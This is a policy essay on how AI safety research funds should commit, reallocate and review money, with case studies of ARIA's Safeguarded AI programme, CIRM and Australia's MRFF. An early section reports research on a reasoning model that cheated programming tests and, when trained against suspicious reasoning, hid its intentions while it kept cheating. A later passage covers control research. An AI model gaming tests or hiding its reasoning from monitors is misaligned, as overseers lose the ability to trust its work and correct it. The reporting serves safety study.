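The idea predates reasoning models. The 2023 survey includes an Anthropic agenda for making a model think out loud and penalising reasoning that looked dangerous. The 2024 edition lists that agenda among those with no public output, and the closest active entry had an estimated staff of one. A fund that dropped the topic at the end of 2024 for lack of activity would have done so just as it became important.

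In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study of a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the team trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. In July about 40 researchers from several companies and universities promoted this kind of monitoring in a paper whose title called it a "fragile" opportunity.

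In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring written reasoning was less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Sparse autoencoders had failed a fair test, but this method had worked on the models researchers developed it for, and then the models changed. The 2024 survey had warned that language models' safety properties "might be lost". One of its examples was that models' written reasoning was, at the time, at least partly faithful to how they reached their answers.

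Suppose a fund had awarded a three-year grant in autumn 2025 to build better monitors. The news about Astra would have arrived with two years of the grant left. Stopping it would not necessarily be right, since less reliable monitors can still be useful and many people will go on using older models. Work on when and why written reasoning stops being a good guide has probably become more valuable. The fund would mainly struggle to find out in time, because a university laboratory that studies last year's models cannot see the change coming. Unless the fund had negotiated its own access to new models, it would depend on what companies choose to publish.

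### When AI does the research

OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated researcher for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The survey's estimate of the project's resources that year is about 30 people and roughly $100 million of computing. OpenAI broke up the team in 2024, but in August 2026 Anthropic ran its own experiment with automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out such research themselves.

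Less ambitious uses show which tasks AI takes over first. Smith and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 dictionary entries each. They had a language model read passages that activate an entry and describe what the entry means. The model then predicted how strongly the entry would respond to other passages, and the researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual responses. At ten minutes per entry, a person would need about 11 years of full-time work to describe a single autoencoder. No grant would have paid for that, so AI made a new kind of study possible as well as replacing some labour.

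The yearly survey is itself grant-funded research, and AI now does part of it. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research used software and language models to collect more than 3,000 links, filter them and sort them into agendas. The compilers found that the AI tools consistently missed some work, so they went through the filtered links by hand. They also had AI try to redraw the categories, but the results "weren't very good". After publication, someone from AE Studio, an alignment research company, complained that the survey listed three of the company's outputs under titles that did not exist. The links were real, but the address given for a critique of the company's work was a placeholder.

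In both examples, AI did well at large, repetitive jobs whose results people could check, but people still had to decide what the categories should be. If that pattern holds, automation will change what a fund should buy before it changes what the fund should study. The fund would need less money for routine experiments and more for computing and for people who can check results. A rule that reserves a fixed share of the budget for salaries, or for one kind of trainee, would become outdated even if every research topic stayed the same.

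The pattern may not hold for long. Arb Research collected the dates that company leaders have given for fully automating AI research. They range from mid-2027 to 2035, all within the life of a ten-year fund created in 2026. These forecasts come from people who sell the technology, so a fund should not plan around any one date, but its founders would be unwise to assume that research will cost the same in its last year as in its first.

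### The UK AI Security Institute's funding calls

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has also funded outside research. The topics of that research changed noticeably between October 2024 and July 2025.

| Call | Opened | Money | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4 million in the first phase | Harms to society, such as deepfakes, misinformation and failures of AI in health care or energy |
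| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | Safeguards against misuse, control of untrustworthy systems, alignment, and society's resilience |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million | Alignment and control, through fields including interpretability, cryptography, complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science |

In under a year, the institute shifted from funding research on AI's effects on society to mainly funding research on the AI systems themselves. Alignment and control were two of the four topics in the Challenge Fund, and later received a much larger programme of their own.

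This is limited evidence of changing priorities, because the calls belonged to separate schemes with different aims, and a topic missing from one had not necessarily lost the institute's support. Politics may also explain some of the differences between the calls. In February 2025 ministers changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. The calls do show that a public funder can add a large new programme within months when the law does not fix the funder's topics.

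The Alignment Project's list is also unusual because it consists largely of academic disciplines. Cryptography will still be a discipline in 2035, and a cryptographer can work on whichever alignment problem seems most important then. A list of disciplines should go out of date more slowly than a list of techniques.

### The case for staying put

Defenders of long commitments can point out that the field's central problems have barely changed in ten years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems, including systems that cheat to get a high score, systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, and supervising systems when checking their work is too expensive. The cheating that Baker's team studied in 2025 is an instance of the first, and DeepMind tested its detectors on unfamiliar requests because of the second. The third, now usually called scalable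 oversight, has its own heading in the 2023 and 2024 surveys. A fund created in 2016 to work on these three problems could have kept the same purpose since then, though it would have needed new methods several times.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) also sorts research agendas by the problem each one might help solve, using a list that the researcher David Dalrymple drew up in 2023. By the compilers' best guess, 24 agendas bore on the difficulty of specifying human values and six on whether an advanced system would accept correction or shutdown. A problem can stay on such a list because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and in that case its persistence is a poor reason to commit money to it.

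The argument for patience is strongest for theory. The theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit, was looking for a rigorous way to explain how neural networks behave. The survey listed the team's 2023 output as "nothing public". The next edition, a year later, listed several papers from the team, including one on estimating the risk of rare failures. A funder that judged the team on its published work in 2023 might have stopped funding it just before the results came out. The papers show that one year is too short to judge the approach, though they do not show that it will work.

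Companies may also neglect some of the slower work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which categorized the safety research that leading developers had published, found signs that some approaches would progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities. Public money that follows only the newest results will tend to go where companies are already spending.

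Sparse autoencoders also illustrate the risk of following fashion. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in them, so a fund that moved with the field would have backed them near the peak of interest. It might then have withdrawn too soon. The same team wrote that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones, and that it could return to the method if its main problems became more tractable. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, which reports a parallel negative result, calls it reasonable for people with a promising idea to pursue a more ambitious version. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, called the loss of interest an overcorrection. Moving scientists between topics is also expensive, at least in biomedicine, where Myers studied it.

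These are good arguments against changing course with every result. They do not justify naming a technique in a fund's law, because the problems stayed stable for a decade while techniques rose and fell within about two years.

### What could support a ten-year commitment

Independent testing of AI systems is probably the safest area for a ten-year funding commitment. The 2023 compilers counted about 63 people working on evaluations, the 2024 edition lists more than 100, and by 2025 the subject had grown large enough to need its own top-level section. Governments will want someone other than the developer to test new systems, whatever those systems turn out to be. But individual tests go out of date quickly. The 2024 compilers expected public alignment tests to become meaningless soon because developers would train models on them. They also noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set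 of hard mathematics problems, had risen from 2% to 25% within six weeks of its launch. A fund should therefore commit to funding testers and let them choose the tests.

A long commitment to theorists is riskier but inexpensive. The compilers found only $123,000 of publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 for the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme with about three people that has appeared in every edition that could be matched. Ten years of support for several such groups would cost less than one year of a large experimental programme, and a proof loses less value than an experiment when new AI models appear. The risk is that the theory never applies to real systems, so supporting several groups with different approaches makes sense.

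Funding for computing, shared software and access to new models should also stay useful, because researchers needed them to test sparse autoencoders and to monitor models' written reasoning, and will need them for whatever comes next. The fund should not fix the amounts in advance, since automation may change how much researchers need to spend on computing relative to salaries.

Control research, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be working against their operators, is a harder case. In the 2023 survey it was the project of one small organisation, Redwood Research. By 2025 Arb Research also named the UK institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among those working on it. Control has grown fast, but so did work on sparse autoencoders, and three years is a short record on which to base a ten-year commitment. A five-year commitment, with a decision at the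 end, would fit the evidence better.

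## Reallocation: moving money within a running programme

A fund in a fast-moving field needs a way to act on what it learns before its money runs out. The most direct way is reallocation, which moves money already committed to the fund from one line of research to another. Unlike diversion, reallocation keeps the money within the fund's purpose.

Reallocation authority is the power to move money within a running programme. A founding instrument that grants it has to settle who may move money, how much, on what grounds, and whom they must tell. Rules can be strict on one of these points and leave another open. For example, the two-thirds exception in California's stem cell law specified who had to agree and on what grounds, but it covered only single proposals and gave nobody the power to move a whole budget line.

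The difficulty also depends on how firmly the money is committed. A fund can easily move money that it has set aside for a topic but promised to nobody. Once it has signed a contract, moving the money means ending someone's project, and perhaps their job.

The clearest public example in AI safety comes from ARIA, the UK's funder of high-risk research. In autumn 2025 it stopped an £18 million award that made up almost a third of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

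### The original plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and became its first director. Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that ordinary testing can include only a limited number of prompts, so a clean result is weak evidence of how an AI model will respond to others. He wanted mathematical guarantees that would cover a whole range of situations.

Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. To have an AI balance an electricity grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety rule, such as a limit on the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Another AI system would then produce a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller obeys the rule, and a small, simple program would check the proof. Checking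 a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so the engineers need not trust the AI that found it. They must still trust the model of the grid, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit it.

The programme had three parts:

- **Tools:** a shared language and software for writing the models and safety rules and for checking proofs
- **Machine learning:** adapting leading AI models to help write the models, find the proofs and train the controllers
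- **Applications:** trying the method in industries such as energy, supply chains and clinical trials

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning part to one organisation. A method for making AI systems obey any specification could also make them obey a harmful one, so ARIA wanted a British non-profit with strong security and a board that would control what it released. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. One organisation would then receive £18 million, though ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.

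### How ARIA stopped the award

The competition for the £18 million opened on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple that ARIA published on 28 November, describes how the competition ended. Dalrymple gave no date for the decision but placed it close to the deadline.

By then Dalrymple thought he would more likely than not select no team. He expected leading AI models to acquire many of the abilities he needed anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable than when the programme began. Even so, he had assumed that he had to finish the selection process. He mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who approved.

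Dalrymple's evidence was that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded his expectations. He said he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not to a single release.

In this account, the decision took two conversations among four people, all of whom worked for ARIA. Dalrymple did not mention consulting the board, a minister or an outside reviewer.

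### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the money to the tools, which had been meant mainly for controllers of physical systems such as power grids. It now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents working together and less formal kinds of knowledge.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification in every possible case, whereas a test covers only the cases someone thought of. Power stations and water systems now often connect over the internet instead of the dedicated wires they once used, and AI is making skilled cyberattacks available to more people. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had produced good evidence that verification helps. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real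 machines, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, succeeded Gur as ARIA's chief executive.

The main obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs, which has grown steeply with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI will greatly reduce this labour. The new plan therefore depends on AI progress as much as the decision to drop the old one did.

By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director and Dalrymple technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she published that month, Ammann confirmed where the £18 million had gone but did not break it down by the four kinds of work on the tools. She gave a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

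Agreement had been central to the original plan. Dalrymple had argued that countries racing to build advanced AI might agree to use it only inside gatekeepers if they believed that the method would be ready within 15 years and would deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He assumed that countries currently expected 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change this to 13 years and 6%. At that point, in his simplified model, cooperating would become a rational choice for each country. These figures were assumptions for a thought experiment, not measurements.

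The doubt about agreement is a more serious problem for the programme than the forecast about AI models. A public funder can still build gatekeepers if companies will soon supply the machine learning, but much of the reason to build them disappears if countries won't agree to use them. Ammann therefore turned the programme toward making society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

### What else ARIA cancelled

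As well as the machine-learning award, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page in mid-2026. That phase was meant to produce working products for two to four selected industries by the end of 2027. Projects from the first phase would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. It told the teams working on the tools that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

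ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved one of its assumptions, that high-risk AI with both peaceful and harmful uses might not become openly available. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general chatbot. A safer public product does little to stop an attacker who can use a powerful model directly, so protecting the attacker's likely targets became more urgent.

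By late 2026, the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme marked the machine-learning part as cancelled. The label "Technical Area 2", which had referred to machine learning, now referred to applications, so the older documents are easy to misread. ARIA was accepting proposals at any time and reviewing them in quarterly batches. It wanted teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate partner tried to break each system. It expected to fund only a few projects, and reserved the right to make no awards in a round or to close the call early. The programme kept its £59 million budget and its planned finish at the end of 2027.

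Cybersecurity fits the programme's purpose, since Dalrymple's original plan listed society's resilience among its aims. But the cancelled work was the part that would have trained AI systems to come with safety guarantees, so the programme now does less to make AI systems themselves safe and more to protect other things from them. Someone who had supported it to make AI systems safe could fairly feel that it had moved away from that goal.

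### What made the change possible

ARIA gives its programme directors a great deal of power. ARIA's *Director of Corporate & Programme Finance* (2022), a recruitment brief, described each programme director as running programmes of up to £50 million, and Safeguarded AI was larger than that. Dalrymple also planned for change from the start, writing that researchers on the theory behind the tools should not be too attached to their first hypothesis and might switch problems every quarter or even every month. ARIA (2024) wrote quarterly reviews into its standard grant agreement for individuals.

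ARIA's legal basis is the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which does not limit it to a particular subject. ARIA may conduct, commission or support scientific research, which the Act defines as research and development in any science, including the social sciences, or in technology. It must have regard to the benefit to the United Kingdom through economic growth, innovation or quality of life. It may give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure.

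The Act works alongside the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (DSIT, 2023), which sets out the relationship between the agency and its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The agreement creates no legal powers, but both sides agreed to follow it. The answers below to the four questions about reallocation authority draw on both documents.

| Question | ARIA's rules |
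|---|---|
| Who may move money? | ARIA, not ministers, chooses its programmes, and it may delegate any of its functions to authorised staff |
| How much? | Neither document caps moves within the year's budget; spending outside that budget or ARIA's delegated limits needs DSIT's approval, and sometimes the Treasury's |
| On what grounds? | Any that ARIA thinks sound, with regard to the benefit to the UK |
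| Whom must ARIA tell? | DSIT receives financial information every month, Parliament receives an annual report, and ARIA publishes the names of those it funds |

Ministers can intervene for national security, and they appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive board members. Otherwise they had no power to order the £18 million award to continue.

The Act bars the dissolution of ARIA for ten years, until February 2032, and even then ministers must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. But these rules protect the agency, not any particular line of research, so ARIA could abandon its machine-learning plan without risking its own existence. An agency that Parliament had created specifically to train gatekeepers would have found it much harder to announce that gatekeepers no longer needed its help.

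ARIA still receives its budget through DSIT, from money that Parliament votes each year, and it loses whatever it has not drawn by the end of the financial year. Its funding is therefore not fully durable, although the government announced a multi-year settlement for it in 2020.

Timing probably mattered as much as the law. ARIA had not chosen a winner, so it had no contract to break and no research team to disband. It had also told applicants that it might fund nobody. If Dalrymple had changed his mind six months later, the same decision would have closed a newly founded non-profit.

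### What it cost the applicants

The applicants lost the most. The June call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages that answered five technical questions and nine about the organisation. Applicants also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million if they won. ARIA encouraged them to bring written commitments from the people they planned to hire.

ARIA had paid a handful of teams to prepare. If it funded all five places, at one or two full-time people each for three and a half months, it paid for one and a half to three person-years of work. The competition was open to everyone, but teams that had missed the first deadline could get only advice, so their work was unpaid. Some had probably used up credibility with donors as well as time. In the interview, ARIA did not mention compensating anyone.

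Stopping at once was still better for applicants than continuing, because shortlisted teams would also have gone through interviews for a competition that would probably have ended without a winner. ARIA's avoidable mistake was opening the £18 million competition in June without first deciding whether the award was still needed. Dalrymple's evidence covered the previous 12 months, so some of it must already have been visible by then. ARIA had also seen the risk, because in April it told applicants they would have to estimate how far general AI progress would improve their results. Settling that question in June might have spared applicants a summer of work.

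Damage to ARIA's reputation is harder to measure. Kydland and Prescott's argument about expectations applies here, since good teams may not enter the next competition if they think ARIA will cancel it. But some researchers may prefer a funder that admits a plan is out of date to one that pays them to carry it out.

### One forecast, and what it left out

ARIA's decision relied heavily on Dalrymple's judgment, although METR's measurements supported him and his superiors agreed. Later evidence makes general progress look at least as fast as he expected. Ammann cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task that would have taken human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. The test is weaker evidence about the particular abilities in the cancelled award, such as training a grid controller that comes with a proof of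 safety.

The forecast also countered only the technical half of the case for the award. ARIA allowed up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisation's structure, governance, security and finances. It was trying to found an independent institution that could hold powerful AI methods in the public interest. Better commercial models do not replace such an institution and may make one more necessary, because the companies that own the models will decide who can use them and on what terms. In the interview Dalrymple explained why the research no longer needed a dedicated team, but he did not discuss the loss of the institution.

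The cut also disrupted plans for the tools. Under the original timetable, the winning organisation was to approve their requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in autumn 2027. Ammann's revised plan lists long-term maintenance as an open question. Cutting one part of a programme can leave gaps in the others, which a funder may miss if it judges each part separately.

The decision would be difficult to reverse. ARIA had allowed about nine months from its first call for proposals to the start of the £18 million project, so if it had changed its mind in May 2026, a new winner could have started in about February 2027, with less than a year of the programme left. ARIA could have hedged more cheaply by awarding perhaps £1 million or £2 million to one team to check whether commercial models were acquiring the missing abilities. That would have kept a few specialists together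 in case the models were not, but left slightly less money for the tools.

### Who could have checked

Few people outside ARIA could have challenged the decision at the time. The agency is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and disappointed applicants cannot use the law to obtain its internal discussions. During ARIA's first ten years, DSIT can start a performance review only with ARIA's agreement. The state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, can examine whether ARIA gets value for money, but an audit would come long after the decision.

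ARIA published more than the Act and the agreement required. It explained the decision within about two months of the deadline, kept the original plan and old calls available, and labelled the cancelled part as cancelled. But the explanations all come from the people who made the decision, and the full revised plan appeared about six months after the interview. Outsiders can follow what ARIA did but cannot see the evidence it weighed or whether anyone inside disagreed.

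This light oversight also helped ARIA act quickly. A large committee would probably have let the selection finish, if only because nobody would have wanted to be responsible for stopping it. It is difficult to get some outside scrutiny without losing that speed.

### Terms for a founding instrument

A fund for AI safety research could copy ARIA's freedom to reallocate money and use a few written terms to reduce these costs. The suggestions below draw on one programme and on economic arguments about commitment and flexibility, so they are reasonable but untested guesses.

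The instrument should define the fund's purpose broadly, naming the harm it exists to reduce but not the methods. It should also say that money freed by ending one project stays in the fund, because managers who expect the treasury to take it back have a reason to keep weak projects going.

**Larger moves would need more approval.** A programme director could move up to 5% of a programme's budget each year without approval, and up to 20% with the chief executive's consent. Anything larger would go to the board, with written advice from two outside researchers who must reply within 30 days. ARIA's move was about 30% of the programme, so it would have needed that advice. If the process had begun at the 1 October deadline, it would have finished before 17 November, when ARIA had planned to tell applicants the result.

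**A fund can leave a share of its money uncommitted.** A 10% reserve would be $5 million for the invented Guaranteed Fund, which has $50 million a year. The yearly surveys show how quickly small agendas can disappear, so a fund that follows the field closely might want more. The reserve has to carry over from year to year. Under ARIA's present rules, any reserve it had not drawn by the end of the financial year would lapse, which encourages the agency to commit money early.

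A small first award lets a fund learn before it makes a large one. ARIA staged its awards this way, but it opened the second stage without publicly asking whether it was still needed. The instrument could require the fund to confirm in writing that a large competition is still needed before applicants begin work on it. It could also guarantee a modest payment to shortlisted applicants if the fund cancels the competition for reasons unrelated to their proposals.

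When a fund ends a contract early, it could make a wind-down payment of six months' salaries so that staff can finish their experiments, share their data and find other work. For a laboratory that receives $2 million a year, mostly for salaries, this would cost about $1 million. The Guaranteed Fund's reserve could cover about five such closures a year if it were spent on nothing else. These payments make each change of direction more expensive, but researchers will be more willing to join a fund that changes direction often if they know how it will treat them.

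Within a month of a large move, the fund should publish what it stopped, what it will pay for instead, what it expects to happen, and what would change its mind, so that people can check its reasons. ARIA already had the means to do this, because it had asked applicants to propose a numerical measure for each of the award's four technical goals and to record how well off-the-shelf AI tools scored at the start. The fund could publish such measures and repeat the test every six months. If the off-the-shelf tools did not improve as forecast, it would have grounds to restart the work while there was still time.

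## Scheduled review, and how often to hold it

A scheduled review is a reassessment of priorities that a fund must carry out at set dates or when a stated event occurs. The power to move money does little good if nobody has to consider whether to move it. ARIA had that power in June 2025, but no rule required it to check whether it still needed the £18 million award before it opened the competition.

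### Reviewing grants and reviewing priorities

Nearly every research fund reviews grants. At CIRM, about three outside scientists scored each application from 1 to 100, and a working group then sorted the applications into tiers, according to the Institute of Medicine committee. The governing board had already chosen the competition's topic and the most it would spend, so the scientists had no say in whether the topic still deserved money.

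A review of priorities is about whether the topic still merits funding, and its conclusion can be quite different from that of a performance review. In 2007 CIRM began paying for shared laboratories, eventually 17 of them, for embryonic work that could not use federally funded space until the federal limits ended in March 2009. In 2011 CIRM gave the programme another $21.5 million after its staff called the programme's performance "exceptional", according to California Stem Cell Report's *California's New $200 Million Stem Cell Spark* (2014). The staff may well have been right about performance, but the original reason for the laboratories had gone two years earlier, and that seems to have counted for little until a panel of outside scientists raised it in 2013.

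### An outside advisory board for CIRM

The Institute of Medicine committee proposed the panel. CIRM had planned separate clinical and industry panels, but the committee wanted a single Scientific Advisory Board with expertise in stem cell science, clinical practice, ethics, industry and regulation, so that CIRM's president would get consistent advice over several years. It wanted most members to come from outside California. The board would comment on ideas for new competitions, suggest others, and help the agency balance laboratory research against clinical trials.

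The advisory board would not make decisions. Its influence would come from publicity, because CIRM's governing board would discuss the advisory board's reports and the president's replies in open session. The committee thought CIRM could do this without a new law, which probably helped. The BMJ (2012) reported that earlier outside reviewers had proposed organisational changes that CIRM never made, partly because many of them needed another public vote.

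CIRM's president, Alan Trounson, appointed eight members, only one of them from California. They met for a day in August 2013 under Sir John Bell, an Oxford professor of medicine. Trounson asked them how to use the agency's last $600 million or so, and what should come first over the next four years. CIRM's *2013 Scientific Advisory Board Report* (2013) contains their main recommendations:

- pick the six to eight projects most likely to succeed in patients, and set aside enough money to get them through early trials
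- keep paying for training, but stop paying for the 17 shared laboratories
- stop limiting some basic research competitions to human cells
- avoid putting a large sum into one flagship project on a single disease

The members disagreed about which cell types to fund. Some wanted to concentrate on embryonic cells, where California was strong, because Japan was investing heavily in reprogrammed ones, while others wanted a broad range. Trounson's staff took the split as a reason to keep funding several types. The staff accepted most of the other advice but kept their emphasis on human cells and left room for outstanding work on other organisms.

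In December 2013 the governing board voted unanimously to set aside $200 million for the chosen projects. Closing the shared laboratories was harder. Twenty scientists signed a letter defending them, and Jeanne Loring of the Scripps research institute wrote that each laboratory received only $200,000 a year and had raised ten times as much from the NIH. Most of the 29 board members could not vote because they had ties to institutions that ran the laboratories. Six of the seven who could vote attended, and the motion to end the funding passed by four votes to none, with two abstentions, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Golden State Milestone* (2013).

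A one-day meeting of people with no formal power redirected about a third of the agency's uncommitted money and ended a programme that had continued for more than four years after its original reason was gone. That is a good result for a day's advice, though defenders of the laboratories argued that the labs had since become essential for training, and those defenders may have been right.

The process had weaknesses. The members heard from CIRM's staff and four scientists whom CIRM funded, but from nobody in industry. They then praised the agency's relations with companies, although many biotechnology firms had complained about those relations. CIRM's president had chosen the members and the two questions put to them, neither of which was about whether stem cells were still the best route to cures. CIRM planned three or four sessions a year, but by September 2014 the advisory board had met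 only once, in private.

In 2020 Proposition 14 provided for a new scientific strategy panel, according to the Genomics Institute at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The measure also reserved money for shared embryonic laboratories, seven years after outside advisers had judged such laboratories no longer worth CIRM's money.

### Australia's duty to renew

Australia made review a legal duty for its Medical Research Future Fund, an endowment worth A$25.2 billion in March 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *MRFF to focus on AI, digital health* (2026). The Australian Government's *Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2015) requires an advisory board to write a Strategy that lasts five years and a list of Priorities that lasts two. A new version must be in force as soon as the old one lapses. The board must consult research organisations and groups that represent patients before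 it writes either document. When it sets the Priorities, it must weigh the burden of disease, the number of people who would benefit, value for money, and what other funders already support.

The advisory board has kept to these intervals, issuing a new list every two years since 2016. Its chair, Ian Frazer, signed the Australian Medical Research Advisory Board's *Medical Research Future Fund (Australian Medical Research and Innovation Priorities 2024-2026) Determination* (2024) on 29 October 2024. The old list lapsed a week later, and the new one took effect the next day. The second Strategy expires in November 2026. In the middle of that year, the government consulted on replacements for the Strategy and the priority list, as set out in the Australian Department of Health's *MRFF Australian Medical Research and Innovation Strategy 2026-2031 and Priorities 2026-2028* (2026).

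It is less clear whether the priorities changed. Antimicrobial resistance came first in the Australian Medical Research Advisory Board's *Australian Medical Research and Innovation Priorities 2016-2018* (2016). By 2024 it was one part of a wider global health theme, and AI and digital health had their own theme. The draft Strategy for 2026 would add new technology to the fund's five-year objectives. These are real shifts of emphasis, but the 2024 consultation started from an edited copy of the 2022 list, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Australian Medical Research and Innovation Priorities 2024-2026 and MRFF Act 2015 Review* (2024), so the advisory board was revising its existing priorities.

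The themes are also very broad. They include prevention, primary care, research infrastructure, commercialisation and the training of researchers, and it is hard to think of a good medical project that would fit none of them. Such a list will seldom go out of date, but it doesn't help the fund decide what to stop. In its *Submission* on the 2026 drafts, the Australian Academy of Science asked for a prioritisation framework and robust evaluation, which suggests that it saw the same gap.

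The list does not bind the government either. The health minister must consider the Priorities but may decide otherwise, and the advisory board does not choose projects. In 2026 the government announced its own investment priorities for the fund, guided by a separate national strategy, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Strategy and funding for a thriving health and medical research sector*.

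Australia's law ensured that reviews took place, while CIRM's voluntary advisory board apparently stopped meeting after one session. That session still probably changed more than any of Australia's renewals. CIRM's money was running out, and the advisers had to say whether particular programmes should continue. Reviews seem to work best when they have a mandatory date and reviewers must consider whether to end programmes, though two cases are limited evidence.

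### A model of the best interval

How often a fund should review its agenda depends on how likely the agenda is to go stale, how much money a stale agenda wastes, and how much a review costs. For example, a hypothetical fund spends £100 million a year. Each year there is a 10% chance that its agenda goes stale, and in a stale year the fund wastes half its money. A review costs £10 million and always corrects the agenda.

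Let h be the yearly chance of going stale and T the number of years between reviews. If the risk is steady, the chance that the agenda is still good t years after a review is e^(−ht). Averaging this over the T years gives the share of the time when the agenda is good, and the rest is the stale share:

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT)

Let K be the cost of a review and L the loss in a stale year, which here is £50 million. The average loss per year is then:

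K/T + L × stale share

When hT is small, the stale share is close to hT/2. The loss is then about K/T + hLT/2, which is lowest at:

T = √(2K/(hL))

A shop can use the same square-root rule to decide how often to reorder stock, balancing the cost of each delivery against the cost of storing goods. For this fund, the best review interval is √(20/5), or two years.

With a review every two years, the fund spends an average of £5 million a year on reviews and loses £4.7 million a year to stale priorities, a combined cost of £9.7 million. With no review for ten years, it loses £18.4 million a year. Holding regular reviews matters much more than how often they are held. The combined annual cost is £12.4 million with yearly reviews, £10.1 million with reviews every three years and £12.7 million with reviews every five years, so even a five-yearly review achieves about two-thirds of the possible saving.

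An annually voted programme of the same size reviews its agenda every year, so it loses £12.4 million a year even without political trouble. If the legislature cancels it, it loses another £40 million in abandoned work and departed staff. At a 15% yearly chance of cancellation, the expected extra loss is £6 million and the total is £18.4 million, the same as for the durable fund with no reviews. Below 15%, the annual programme has the lower expected loss.

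The annual programme does worse than a durable fund reviewed every two years, even if nobody ever cancels it, because it pays for twice as many reviews. But if each yearly vote came with a perfect, free review, the annual programme would be better until the chance of cancellation reached about 18%. Assuming a perfect review favours the annual programme, since Congress passed about 25 budgets without changing the AIDS share at the NIH.

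New York's stem cell programme lasted 14 years before the state stopped funding it, which would suggest a cancellation rate of about 7% a year. Including Maryland's programme, which has run since 2007, lowers the estimate to about 3%. At either rate, the annual programme in the example does better than a durable fund that never reviews its priorities, but worse than one that does. Two programmes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the model also assumes that a cancelled programme restarts at once, which New York's did not.

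The results change a good deal with the speed of the field:

| Yearly chance of going stale | Best interval by the formula | Yearly loss at that interval | Yearly loss with no review for ten years | Chance of cancellation at which the annual programme matches the unreviewed fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (slow field) | 4 years | £4.9 million | £5.8 million | None: it does worse even if never cancelled |
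| 10% | 2 years | £9.7 million | £18.4 million | 15% |
| 40% (fast field) | 1 year | £18.8 million | £37.7 million | 47% |

In the slow field, review saves less than £1 million a year, and a durable fund could reasonably skip it. In the fast field, a durable fund with no reviews is better than an annual programme only if the legislature would cancel the annual programme almost every other year. Critics of insulation are right about such a fund. Annual review halves the loss, but the fund still wastes nearly a fifth of its budget.

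### Where the model fails

A review costs much more than the reviewers' fees. CIRM paid about $700,000 for the Institute of Medicine study when it was awarding about $300 million a year. If that fee, scaled to the £100 million fund, were the whole cost, the formula would give a review every four months, which would be absurd. Reviews also take up staff time, delay competitions and unsettle researchers whose work is under discussion. The £10 million in the example is meant to cover all of this, but it is a guess, and the best interval depends on it.

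The model also leaves out mistakes by reviewers, who may drop a good line of research because a newer one is getting attention. Suppose this happens in one review in five, and each mistake costs £50 million in lost teams and results. The average cost of a review then doubles to £20 million, and the best interval lengthens from two years to about 2.8.

Old lines of research sometimes produce useful results late, so a year that looks stale may not be wasted. CIRM's embryonic stem cell projects could have seemed dated in 2008, but trials with cells from embryonic lines gave promising results in 2025. If only half of the apparent loss in a stale year is real, the best interval between reviews is again about 2.8 years. Both corrections favour longer intervals, but neither comes close to justifying ten years without a review.

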